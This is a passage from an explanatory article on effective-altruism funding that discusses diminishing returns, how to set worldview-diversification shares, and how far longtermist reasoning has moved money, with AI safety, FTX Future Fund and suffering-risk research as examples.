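| 4,000 times as much | Nearly everything | About $6 |

The last row uses the advantage that AI safety had over bednets in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate with 10^14 future lives. Diminishing returns therefore spread the money when the causes are close in effectiveness, but give little protection against an outlook with astronomical stakes, the case that worried Chappell. They would protect more if effectiveness fell more steeply as spending grew.

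A third participant doubted that returns diminish much for most donors in the movement. This is probably right for someone with $1,000 to give, but it is less plausible for a funder committing billions, and Reid accepts that each extra dollar achieves less as GiveWell's grants grow. The reader who raised the objection pointed out that the foundation gave only about 0.001 per cent of the world's output in 2025, so perhaps even a funder that large should concentrate on whatever everyone else neglects. But AI safety is a tiny part of the world economy, and an extra billion dollars a year greatly reduces the amount of good work left to fund.

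#### Who sets the shares?

The shares are the weakest part of the proposal, and Chappell calls their arbitrariness "a real cost". Basing them only on credibility ignores how much is at stake, which seems wrong when one outlook concerns a few people and another concerns billions. But he doesn't see how to take the stakes into account without letting the largest ones dominate again.

Even the credibility of each outlook may not determine its share of a person's money. Outlooks can overlap, so she might be 90 per cent sure that chickens matter and also 90 per cent sure that future people do. These add up to 180 per cent, so she needs another rule to divide her money.

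A reader who was supporting about three charities asked how many agents an ordinary person could manage. Chappell suggested starting with three broad aims: reducing suffering, reliably increasing what humanity can do, and backing long shots with very high stakes. He would add another only if a deeper principle was involved, for instance if he came to think that relieving animal suffering was a different kind of aim from relieving human suffering. The advice is workable, but two equally thoughtful people could follow it and end up with very different budgets.

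### Which steps have moved money?

Concern about AI has motivated by far the most funding, but the grants don't show which step persuaded the donors. Research on controlling AI could help people alive today, protect a vast future and prevent astronomical suffering, so a donor can fund it without choosing among these goals.

A clearer sign of strong longtermism would be a decision to stop funding bed nets and chicken welfare, but Coefficient Giving has kept funding both. The FTX Future Fund came closer to strong longtermism. Funded by Bankman-Fried's fortune, it planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, but it closed when his company collapsed that November. Many individuals have gone further than the institutions by choosing their careers because of concern for the far future.

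A few small research organisations work on reducing the risk of astronomical suffering, and the idea of cooperating with distant civilisations has led to a research programme that the Center on Long-Term Risk no longer prioritises. Fanaticism, infinite ethics and the simulation argument have led mostly to papers, blog posts and at least one Oxford thesis. Caution is probably one reason, and another is that these steps seldom suggest projects to fund.
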